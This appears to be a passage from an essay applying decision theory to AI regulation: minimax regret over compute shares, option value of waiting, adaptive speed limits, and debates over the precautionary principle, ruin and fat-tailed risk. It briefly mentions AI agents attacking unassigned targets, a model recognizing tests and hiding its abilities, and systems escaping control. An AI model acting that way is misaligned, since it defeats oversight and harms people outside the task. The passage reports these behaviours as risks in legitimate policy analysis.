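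*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) applies minimax regret to rules for how an AI company uses its computing power. In the model, a company at full speed puts 50% of that power into making its systems more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A regulator can require more safety research, but the requirement must not delay any advance by more than 12 months or deprive customers of more than a set share of the services they would otherwise have received during the period of rapid progress. In the main case, that share is 11.5%.

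The regulator has to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities that differ in how productive the research is, whether it also makes AI more capable, and whether the danger continues after progress stops, among other things. For each possibility, he measures a rule's regret as the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the best rule for that possibility. The best rule depends on whether customers can use the computing power that becomes free when the race to build more capable systems ends.

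| Can customers use the freed computing power? | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, at once | 50% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 5.90 points |
| No | 41% | 14% | 45% | 4.86 points |

Not knowing how productive safety research is makes very little difference here. In the ten possibilities where safety work doesn't also speed up capability, the chosen rules come within 0.15 points of the best informed rule. The regrets are larger when safety work does speed up capability, because it then delays progress less and customers lose less, so an informed regulator would have required more of it. Gan finds that, if customers can use the freed computing power, knowing in advance whether safety work speeds up capability would remove the regret.

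A safety share of about 14% comes mostly from the budget, though it looks like a moderate compromise. If customers can use the freed computing power, the safety share rises to 30.5% when the regulator is willing to give up 34.5% of their services, and to 41.5% when it is willing to give up 69.1%. Minimax regret determines how to divide whatever sacrifice people have already decided to make, not how large it should be.

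A rule with a small regret can also leave a high chance of catastrophe. Gan writes, "Robustness within this set does not mean low risk." If safety research works as Gan assumes in his baseline, the rule in the first row of the table cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. If the danger continues at full strength after progress stops, the chance is still 99.25%. The rule's regret in that case is zero, because no other rule of its kind within the budget would have done better.

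## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

Most of the rules in the last section are for decisions made only once, but governments can often delay a decision until they know more. Waiting is a middle action between going ahead now and never going ahead, but the economic case for it doesn't depend on its being in the middle.

### What it is worth to wait

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered wild land that people could develop or preserve before anyone knew how much it was worth in its wild state. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build later, but they can't bring back a forest after destroying it. If they will learn more about the forest's value in the meantime, keeping it for now has an extra value that a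 comparison of average benefits leaves out. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are neutral toward risk.

Option value is what it's worth to keep a choice open until more is known. For an invented example, suppose that going ahead with a technology at once brings 100 if it's safe, which has an 80% chance, and −300 if it's dangerous. Nobody can undo the decision. Going ahead then has an expected value of

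0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300) = 20.

Never going ahead is worth 0, so people who had to decide today would go ahead. Now suppose they can wait for one period, which costs a tenth of whatever the technology brings, and that by the end of it they know whether the technology is safe. They go ahead only if it is:

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72.

The option value is the gain over the best choice available today, 72 − 20 = 52. All of it comes from the information. If people wait and learn nothing, they face the same gamble a period later, worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−270) = 18, which is less than the 20 from going ahead at once. Delay loses 2 and the information adds 54. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule that a business should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the information is expected to be worth.

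Waiting can be worthwhile even if people don't learn everything. Suppose a dangerous technology gives a clear warning during the wait with probability r, and a safe one never gives a false alarm. Waiting is then worth 18 + 54r, which is more than 20 once r is above about 4%. The threshold is this low because waiting loses little of what the technology brings. If waiting lost half of it, r would have to be above 33%.

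The next table keeps the cheap wait and the full information, and varies the chance that the technology is dangerous.

| Chance that it's dangerous | Go ahead now | Wait, then decide | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92 | 88 | 0 |
| 10% | 60 | 81 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 72 | 0 |
| 46% | −84 | 49 | 0 |
| 90% | −260 | 9 | 0 |

If the only choices were to go ahead now or never, anyone who put the risk below 25% should go ahead and anyone who put it above 25% should refuse. Once waiting is possible, everyone who puts the risk above about 3% should wait. That includes both an optimist at 10% and a pessimist at 90%, who would otherwise have wanted opposite policies. Here, waiting deserves support as a middle action from people with very different beliefs, because each of them expects to gain from the information it provides. But if waiting resolves less of the uncertainty, they may disagree again when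 it ends.

### When the argument holds

The 1974 argument applies only when people are uncertain, have a choice they can't reverse, and can learn more before making it. The OECD handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* adds that people gain nothing from delay if they can't resolve their ignorance.

Irreversibility on its own is a weak reason to wait, partly because the word covers so much. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post by a writer on effective altruism, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could undo it. In the example, suppose people could withdraw a dangerous technology after one period, limiting the total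 loss to L instead of 300. Going ahead is then worth 80 − 0.2L, which beats waiting whenever L is below 40. When people can correct a mistake before it causes much loss, they should go ahead and learn from the result.

Larry Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) gives a general proof that, for all-or-nothing choices, the prospect of better information can turn a decision to commit into a decision to wait, but not the reverse. This is because future information is useful only to someone who still has a choice to make.

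He also considered choices of degree. In one case, a planner can pave any share of some farmland now and more of it later, but can't turn highway back into farmland. The more the planner expects to learn, the less land the planner should pave now. Suppose that next year an extra acre of farmland will be worth either 40 more than an acre of highway or 40 less, with even chances. If the planner won't find out which, keeping the acre is worth 0 on average. If the planner will find out, they can keep the acre in the first case and pave it in the second, so keeping it for now is worth 20 on average. This supports paving less, but not paving nothing. Arrow and Fisher likewise concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the harmful activity to some extent.

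The result is less reliable when today's choice changes tomorrow's payoffs as well as tomorrow's options. Epstein showed that a family that will soon learn more about its investments might spend more now, even though spending is irreversible. Better information makes each saved dollar more useful, but it also means that the family needs fewer saved dollars to be comfortable later.

Pollution that builds up over time raises the same difficulty. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that use a product whose harm depends on their total use. Both face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to learn more about it. That society has a reason to "learn then act", since waiting lets it fit its effort to the size of the problem. It also has a reason to "act then learn". If the news is good, it will use much more of the product and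 so be exposed to more of whatever uncertainty remains, and a careful society prepares for greater risk by making sacrifices early.

They proved that, in their model, the prospect of information justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. If v is the utility of consumption x, risk aversion is −v″/v′ and measures how much people dislike a gamble. Prudence is −v‴/v″ and measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. For the utility functions economists use most often, risk aversion is γ/x and prudence is (γ + 1)/x, so the condition is γ < 1, with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) as the dividing line. Many economic models assume a γ above 1, and then the prospect of better science is a reason to use more of the product now.

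Economists still disagree about how often such reversals matter. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that conditions like this one guarantee the 1974 result but aren't necessary for it, and that the cases where it actually fails are special and probably unimportant in practice. Neither side disputes the all-or-nothing case. Building a superintelligence that may escape control resembles that case, since one success could commit everyone to the consequences. Harms that grow with the amount of use, such as the gradual spread of misinformation, are more like the pollution case.

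Even where the effect holds, it may matter much less than other disagreements. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than how people valued the forests to begin with.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

The invented example had an irreversible loss on only one side. The OECD points out that climate policy has one on each side, because money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered and damage to the climate can't be undone. People who oppose slowing AI name several irreversible losses from doing so: deaths during the delay, a lost lead over rival countries, a temporary restraint that becomes permanent, and investment that never returns.

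Deaths are the most certain harm from delaying AI. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose, generously, that AI would have saved them all. If we count only people alive today and weigh each life equally, a year's delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 60 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If AI would have saved a tenth of them, the threshold is 0.075 points. Death is as final for each of those people as extinction would be, so the harm from delay is also irreversible, but extinction would kill far more people. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations will see a larger difference, since extinction prevents all of them from living.

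Permanent restraint would be a different kind of loss, because it would destroy the option that waiting is meant to protect. Suppose people who wait have a chance q of never going ahead, and that never going ahead is worth 0. Waiting is then worth 72 × (1 − q), which is more than 20 as long as q is below about 72%. Someone who agrees with wolajacy that never developing superintelligence would be a terrible fate might value that outcome at −50 instead. Waiting is then better only if q is below about 43%, a much stricter limit that still allows a substantial risk of never going ahead.

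The historical record on whether decisions about technology can be reversed is mixed. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and came back both times. Nuclear power did worse. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) reports that safety fears after the Three Mile Island accident halted construction of new nuclear plants. But it also describes an earlier case in which developing a technology locked people into it. Heavy-water reactors were probably safer and at first cheaper to run, but light-water reactors won because the United States had chosen them for submarines, and other designs fell behind.

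A lost lead matters because of what the rival might do with it. Suppose that while one country waits, there is a chance r that a rival goes ahead with the untested technology. If the rival does, everyone faces the same 20% chance of −300, and the country that waited gets only 50 if things go well. Its expected value in that case is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 300 = −20, so waiting is worth 72 − 92r, which is more than 20 if r is below about 57%. Countries can sometimes catch up, as the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. With superintelligence, they might not have that long, and a rival who used it to establish a permanent dictatorship would cause a loss as irreversible as extinction.

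Both sides involve irreversible losses, but those losses can differ in size, in probability, and in whether anyone would be left who could recover from them, so they don't automatically cancel out.

The size of the benefits matters as well. If a safe technology brought 1,000 instead of 100, going ahead at once would be worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 60 = 740, and waiting would be worth 0.8 × 900 = 720. Someone can therefore accept that the danger is 20% and still favour going ahead, provided that the benefits are large enough and a delay loses a tenth of them. A loss that large is doubtful. If the benefits would last for thousands of years, a few years' delay would lose far less than a tenth. With a loss of 1%, waiting is worth 792 and is again the better choice. People who care mainly about what AI will do within their own lifetimes have more reason to think that a delay would lose a large share of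 the benefits.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Option value also depends on where the information comes from. In the example, people learned just by letting time pass. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes the same assumption in a larger model. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If the disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back, and a more capable technology does more harm.

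In their model, if μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) as long as nothing happens. In their example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should gradually adopt a new technology that could cause a disaster, beginning with the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely. This holds even though the planner in their model is neutral toward risk. Full adoption takes about 40 years when the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years when it adds 1.8 points. A technology that adds more to growth should spread more slowly, partly because its damage would also grow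 faster, and partly because a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

Gradual adoption works for much the same reason as Manski's split of a population between two treatments, since damage occurs only in the sectors that have adopted the technology. Neither protects against a system that could escape human control.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their model that a disaster becomes apparent just as quickly whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. They say they chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that early use might increase the risks or help people learn.

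In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, showed how much depends on that assumption. He calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only when people use the technology. His model has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

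The table below shows the best share of the economy to adopt the technology in the first period, calculated from his model with invented numbers. Adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harm causes a loss of 3 per period if it occurs, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

| Chance that it's harmful | Nobody can learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
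|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | all | all | all |
| 30% | all | all | 59% |
| 35% | none | all | 46% |
| 45% | none | all | none |
| 60% | none | none | none |

When people can reverse adoption, the chance to learn favours adopting quickly. If the chance of harm is 35% or 45%, the technology is a bad bet for a single period, but it's worth adopting everywhere for one period to find out whether to keep it. When people can't reverse adoption, the chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist bolder, and both may prefer partial adoption. This supports a middle action, but with these numbers only when the chance of harm is between about 21% and 37%. Below that range the whole economy should adopt the technology at once, and above it nobody should.

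Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. He thinks laboratory tests can miss how people change their behaviour once a technology is widespread. For instance, a school may find that an AI system makes exams harder to run without seeing that, over several years, it gives students new ways to learn. His *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* finds that making companies pay for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them beforehand. David Sacks similarly prefers product liability to approval. However, the model behind this finding caps the harm at twice the gain from a single step of innovation, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

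Learning by doing has a similar limit, because it helps only when a harmful technology causes small harms first and people can respond to them before a catastrophe. Whether advanced AI meets these conditions is one of the main points in dispute. AI agents have already attacked targets that nobody told them to attack, and a society that had waited before building agents wouldn't have seen it happen. But people might get no warning before they build a system able to defeat every attempt to control it. Amodei's view combines both kinds of learning. He holds that researchers could learn little from the models of 2023 but can learn a great deal from today's. On this view, people had to build more capable systems to have something worth studying, and now need time to study them.

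### Speed limits that adapt

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale it back down. The further the firm scales it, the more society gains if the technology is good and the more it loses if the technology is bad. Information about whether it is good or bad can arrive because the technology has reached a higher level, because time has passed, or only after both, as when a side effect takes years to appear.

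The firm is more willing to gamble than society is. Its payoff is g(v), where v is society's payoff and g is a curve that gets steeper as v rises. The curve can represent a firm that captures an unusually large part of the gains or bears only part of the harm. The firm knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does. The regulator does not know exactly what the firm has learned or the exact shape of g.

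Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator's best policy, among all combinations of taxes and limits, is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the firm can scale the technology only up to the level the regulator would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. The limit changes as the regulator learns. The firm can scale more slowly without paying anything.

Their first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case than the speed limit, where the worst case covers anything the firm might have learned and any appetite for gambling the model allows. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can't do better than its own plan. So no policy can guarantee more than that plan delivers. The speed limit also never delivers less than the plan. If the firm stays at the limit, it follows the regulator's plan. If it goes more slowly, it must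 have a reason, such as private evidence that the technology is dangerous. Since the firm is keener to gamble than society, any evidence that persuades it to hold back is also good enough for society, so its departures from the plan can only help.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy, which matters because a firm that expects the regulator to give in later may behave differently now. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no alternative that would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best worst case. Other policies, which add payments below the limit, can match its worst case at the start, but the regulator would later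 want to change them.

Both results still hold when people can also use the time to fix the danger, as long as repairs don't get easier as the technology grows. In the first example, if waiting also fixed half of the dangerous cases, it would be worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 instead of 72.

The theorems don't support a moderate speed, although the term "speed limit" may suggest one. In the first example, the regulator would pause the technology by setting the limit at zero for one period, then remove the limit if the technology proved safe. If the regulator would learn nothing by waiting, the best limit would let the firm go ahead at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo say it is still an open question where to set the limits, who should set them and how to enforce them.

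The worst-case guarantee also protects only against what the regulator doesn't know about the firm, not against what nobody knows about the technology. The regulator and the firm start with the same probability that the technology is bad, and the regulator knows how much society would gain or lose at each level. Someone who puts the danger at 2% would work out a very different limit from someone who puts it at 90%, and the theorems don't determine which to use. The regulator must also be able to see how far the firm has gone and stop it at the limit. For AI, that means measuring capability well enough to write a cap on it. And if a firm were more cautious than society, perhaps because it feared lawsuits, a limit couldn't make it go faster.

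Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 call for a six-month pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The second reason is a fair point in favour of learning by doing. The first is weaker, because a decision can turn out well and still have been a mistake. In the first example, people who went ahead at once would have an 80% chance of getting 100, and those who got it could say afterwards that waiting would have given them 10 less. Waiting was still the better choice given what they knew, because its expected value was 72, against 20 for going ahead.

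Finally, the model has one firm and one regulator. If firms elsewhere can scale the same technology without a limit, restricting one firm no longer keeps the choice open for everyone, and the regulator has to account for how the other firms are likely to respond.

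## The precautionary principle and its critics

A regulator who sets a speed limit still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous. Environmental law has often tried to do without one by using the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting on serious threats that science hasn't confirmed. The idea goes back to German environmental policy in the 1970s. Sunstein (2003) reported in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that variations on it had appeared in at least fourteen international documents. Its supporters point to cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent much of the harm.

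### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, it bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". They can still refuse a measure for other reasons, such as thinking it costs too much.

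Strong versions of the principle require more. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and declared that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even when some cause-and-effect links remain unproven. They added that whoever proposes an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

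The philosopher Neil Manson (2002), in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle*, found the same three parts in every version: a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. The table divides four versions into these parts. The philosopher Daniel Steel considers the third in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, and the last is Sunstein's description of the strong principle he attacks.

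| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't postpone cost-effective measures on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links unproven | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
| Considered by Steel | Catastrophe | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Phase out the activity or restrict it significantly |
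| Attacked by Sunstein | Any possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculative evidence is enough | Regulate, even at high cost |

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, shifting the burden of proof usually means that developers must show safety to some agreed standard, not prove absolute safety. The shift also gives them a reason to study their own products, whereas a company that is allowed to sell anything not proven harmful has a reason to avoid such research.

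With AI, who bears the burden of proof could decide whether models are released at all. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, wants companies to show before each release that the risk is small. But he also argues that current tests can't show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, and a model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. If he's right, putting the burden on developers would halt them until better tests exist, while nearly every model would be released if critics had to prove it dangerous.

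### Risks on every side

Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that the strong principle gives no guidance at all, because every option, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. Halting AI might lead to the deaths of patients whom AI would have cured, so a rule against all possible risks forbids the halt as well as the technology.

He then argues that so many people find the principle useful because habits of mind hide some of the risks from them. People mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is kind, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect probabilities and overlook the side effects of regulation. These habits don't all favour caution about AI, because dangers come to mind more easily when people have seen them happen, and nobody has seen a superintelligence cause harm.

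One reply is that Sunstein chose an unusual version of the principle. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the harms of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Steel examined past cases that critics cite as excessive precaution. In many of them governments had never regulated, and where they had, the measures were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Steel concludes that institutions are biased towards delay, because the gains from carrying on are immediate and go to influential people, while the harms are uncertain or distant.

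This reply to Sunstein works better for saccharin than for AI. Halting frontier AI would be broad and expensive, and people on both sides of the debate point to severe harms. Even if the principle applied only to catastrophes, someone who fears a rival's superintelligence and someone who fears their own country's could still invoke it against each other.

Sunstein also dismisses the weak version, because he thinks everyone already accepts it. But companies and governments cited the lack of proof to argue against regulating asbestos and other substances. Steel adds that the weak version limits which methods people may use. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so a government that refuses to act until it has them is treating uncertainty as a reason for inaction.

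Sunstein proposed two replacements for the precautionary principle. The first, from *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006), applies to irreversible harms. Under it, regulators who don't know how large or likely such a harm is should pay for the option of preventing it later. Under the second, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case. In a paper named after that principle, Sunstein defended it on three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help only later, and uncertainty differs from risk.

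Sunstein has since become less confident about eliminating the worst case. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he says that doing so raises serious problems if it is very costly, gives up large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. Opponents of an AI halt make all three complaints. Sunstein ends the paper with what he calls a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

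His most practical suggestion is break-even analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without knowing the exact figure. This works only if the whole range falls on one side of the cost. In the earlier example, a measure was worth taking if the risk was above 5%, and estimates of the risk ran from 2% to 90%. Break-even analysis can't settle that case, though it would if the measure were cheap enough to be worth taking at a 1% risk.

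### Peterson's proof of incoherence

In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), the philosopher Martin Peterson argues that no serious version of the principle can work as a rule for choosing actions. He calls an outcome "fatal" if it's bad enough to trigger the principle, and shows that four conditions can't all hold at once.

- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, and the chances aren't negligible, choose the other act.
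- Trade-off: if an act's ordinary results get somewhat worse, some fall in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- Dominance: don't prefer an act to one whose results are at least as good whatever happens.
- Order: preferences rank all the acts consistently.

A hypothetical choice between two pesticides shows how the trade-off and precaution conditions conflict. The strong pesticide gives a good harvest but has a 10% chance of poisoning a region, while the weak one gives a poor harvest and has a 5% chance. Under the trade-off condition, some reduction in the chance of poisoning exactly makes up for the poorer harvest. If a reduction from 10% to 5% does so, a farmer should be indifferent between the two pesticides, but the precaution condition requires the farmer to prefer the weak one.

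In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts that the proof is valid but disputes its conditions. The proof assumes that people can list all the possible outcomes and say which are more likely. Many defenders of the principle want to use it when people can't do this, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, which took people by surprise. Boyer-Kassem also rejects the trade-off condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof, because someone who accepts the principle thinks that no ordinary benefit makes up for a fatal outcome.

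The last objection is to Peterson's precaution condition, which compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each act. Boyer-Kassem imagines a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose method Y kills the team in one situation, which has a 20% chance, and method X kills it in five situations, each with a chance of about 10%. X is far more dangerous, with a total risk of about 50%, but the condition compares 10% with 20% and recommends X. If the engineers describe the five situations as one, it recommends Y instead. The recommendation therefore depends on how people word the problem, which no defender of precaution wants.

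Boyer-Kassem shows that the proof fails, but not that any version of the principle is coherent. The objection to trade-offs also creates a problem, because a person who would accept no benefit in exchange for a chance of death could never drive to a restaurant unless that chance was small enough to ignore. So the principle needs a threshold below which people may ignore a risk.

### Steel's requirements

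Steel's version of the principle starts from the rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Anyone applying it then specifies a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy that are proportionate to one another, which for him means meeting two requirements. Consistency requires that a version that recommends a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly precaution that meets the consistency requirement.

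His procedure is to set a safety target, then use the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice. Suppose the target is to avoid human extinction. If a merely conceivable route to extinction is enough to trigger the principle, it rules out building superintelligence, but it also rules out a ban, since an asteroid might arrive that only a superintelligence could have deflected. Consistent advice therefore requires a stricter condition. If that condition is scientific proof, neither option triggers the principle, and uncertainty again becomes a reason for inaction. A standard such as "a plausible mechanism with some evidence behind it" lies between these two.

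People disagree about whether a ban passes at that standard. Those who fear that a secret project in an authoritarian state would end in catastrophe think there's a plausible mechanism for catastrophe with or without a ban. Those who expect inspectors to find any large cluster of chips think there's one only without a ban. Steel's procedure doesn't settle this, but it turns a dispute about attitudes to risk into one about verification, on which people can gather evidence.

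### Gardiner's conditions, applied to a halt

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends the principle as a restricted use of maximin. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, most people would choose B. Gardiner uses John Rawls's three conditions for maximin and adds a fourth, that the threats must be realistic. The question here is whether a halt to frontier AI meets all four.

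Maximin applies only when people lack reliable probabilities. Most parties to the AI dispute would accept that they do, given how far apart the estimates are. But some people are uncertain only within limits. Someone who is sure that the risk is at least 10% doesn't need maximin to oppose racing, and someone who is sure that it's below one in a million will say the condition isn't met.

People must also care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, which is the most disputed condition. The extra $50 hardly matters to the person choosing between the bullet and the slap, but cures for fatal diseases matter greatly to the people who have them. Economists who model planners as placing little value on extra wealth will find the condition easier to meet than wolajacy, who regards never developing superintelligence as a terrible fate. The condition is also easier to meet for a pause than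 for a ban, because a pause delays the gains for people who live to see its end, while a permanent ban denies them to everyone.

Maximin requires that the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes, and almost everyone agrees that extinction is unacceptable. But the option it selects must also guarantee something better, and a halt in one country can't do that if others go on building. So the condition may hold for a halt that everyone joins and can verify but fail for one that a single company makes alone.

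Finally, the threat must be realistic. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as an existential risk and found many bold claims with little support. Some of the papers made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious or sentient. The review is a fair criticism of those papers, but the main argument for the danger doesn't depend on conscious machines. In Häggström's version, it depends on systems that are far better than people at the skills useful for taking control and have goals that differ from ours. The reviewers ran their search in September 2024, before the cyberattacks by AI agents that helped persuade Amodei.

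People can disagree about which action is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a dying lake that iron acetate might save. In his example, losing the lake has a value of −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink there has a value of −5.

| Choice | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers by itself | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
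| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Minimax regret favors adding the chemical, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, so he calls doing nothing the precautionary choice. Other writers on the principle prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. A halt that sacrifices a great deal and fails to prevent catastrophe would be like adding the chemical to a lake that dies anyway.

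### Ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues (2014), gives a different reason for strictness. A gambler who goes bankrupt can't play on and win the money back. If each round carries a chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n rounds is

(1 − p)^n,

which falls towards zero however small p is. Comparing the average costs and benefits of a single round misses this. Taleb and colleagues apply the principle only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible ruin. They don't apply it to small nuclear power plants, because the damage from an accident would stay local.

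The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the cumulative chance of extinction would pass 50% with the 35th release.

The calculation depends on the risks being independent and staying the same size. If there's a 2% chance that advanced AI is uncontrollable, and all releases share this one danger, the total risk never exceeds 2%, and each release that goes well is a little reassuring. If instead the first release carries a 2% risk and safety work halves the risk with each later release, the total stays below 4% however many releases follow. So the argument from ruin is a strong reason against taking the same risk forever, but a weaker one against taking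 a limited number of risks that shrink over time. No society avoids the risk of ruin completely, since one that rejects AI still faces pandemics and nuclear war.

### When a small chance of a huge loss dominates

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion from within cost-benefit analysis in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His result concerns fat tails, which are probabilities that shrink slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

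Total expected deaths depend on how quickly disasters become less likely as they become deadlier. Suppose there's a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people, which contributes 10,000 expected deaths. Now add rarer disasters, each twice as deadly as the one before. If each is a quarter as likely as the last, they contribute 5,000, then 2,500, and so on, and the total never passes 20,000. If each is half as likely, every one contributes another 10,000 and the total grows without limit. If each is two-thirds as likely, each contributes more than the last, so the rarest disasters matter most.

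In Weitzman's model, the loss has no upper limit because each further fall in people's consumption hurts more than the last. The tail is fat because scientists have to estimate from limited data how widely future warming could vary. Under both assumptions, there is no limit to what people today should give up to guarantee a little more consumption in the future. He called this the dismal theorem and described it as a kind of generalized precautionary principle. He concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends heavily on how bad analysts allow the worst case to be, so a precise figure can mislead. He didn't conclude that society should spend everything on the climate.

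The sum above depends heavily on that limit. If the largest disaster kills everyone alive, about 8 billion people, the total is about 140,000 expected deaths when each disaster is half as likely as the last, and about 1.7 million when each is two-thirds as likely. Häggström cites an estimate that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Counting their lives too raises the totals to about 340,000 and 530 million.

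William Nordhaus, an economist who built one of the standard models of climate policy, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat, people are extremely averse to large losses, and society cannot learn and act in time. He also objected to the assumption that losses have no limit, because it implies that society should pay almost anything to remove the tiniest chance of a killer asteroid, and nobody behaves that way.

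Nordhaus's objection is strong against theories with unlimited losses, but it offers little reassurance about AI. If the risk of extinction is 2%, the expected loss is 160 million of 8 billion lives, without assuming a fat tail or infinite loss. The dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus matters more to people who think the risk is about one in a million and wonder whether that is still too high.

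### Far-fetched possibilities

Häggström objects to a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He wouldn't object at all if the chance were one in 10^30. Crossing a street is probably more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. Yet some estimates of how many people might live in the future are so large that even a one-in-10^30 chance gives trillions of expected deaths, and anyone who took such calculations literally could never cross a street.

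In 2003 Peterson described a version of the precautionary principle that rules out any option with a chance, however small, of a sufficiently terrible outcome. Every option has such a chance, including a worldwide ban on AI, so this version rules out all of them.

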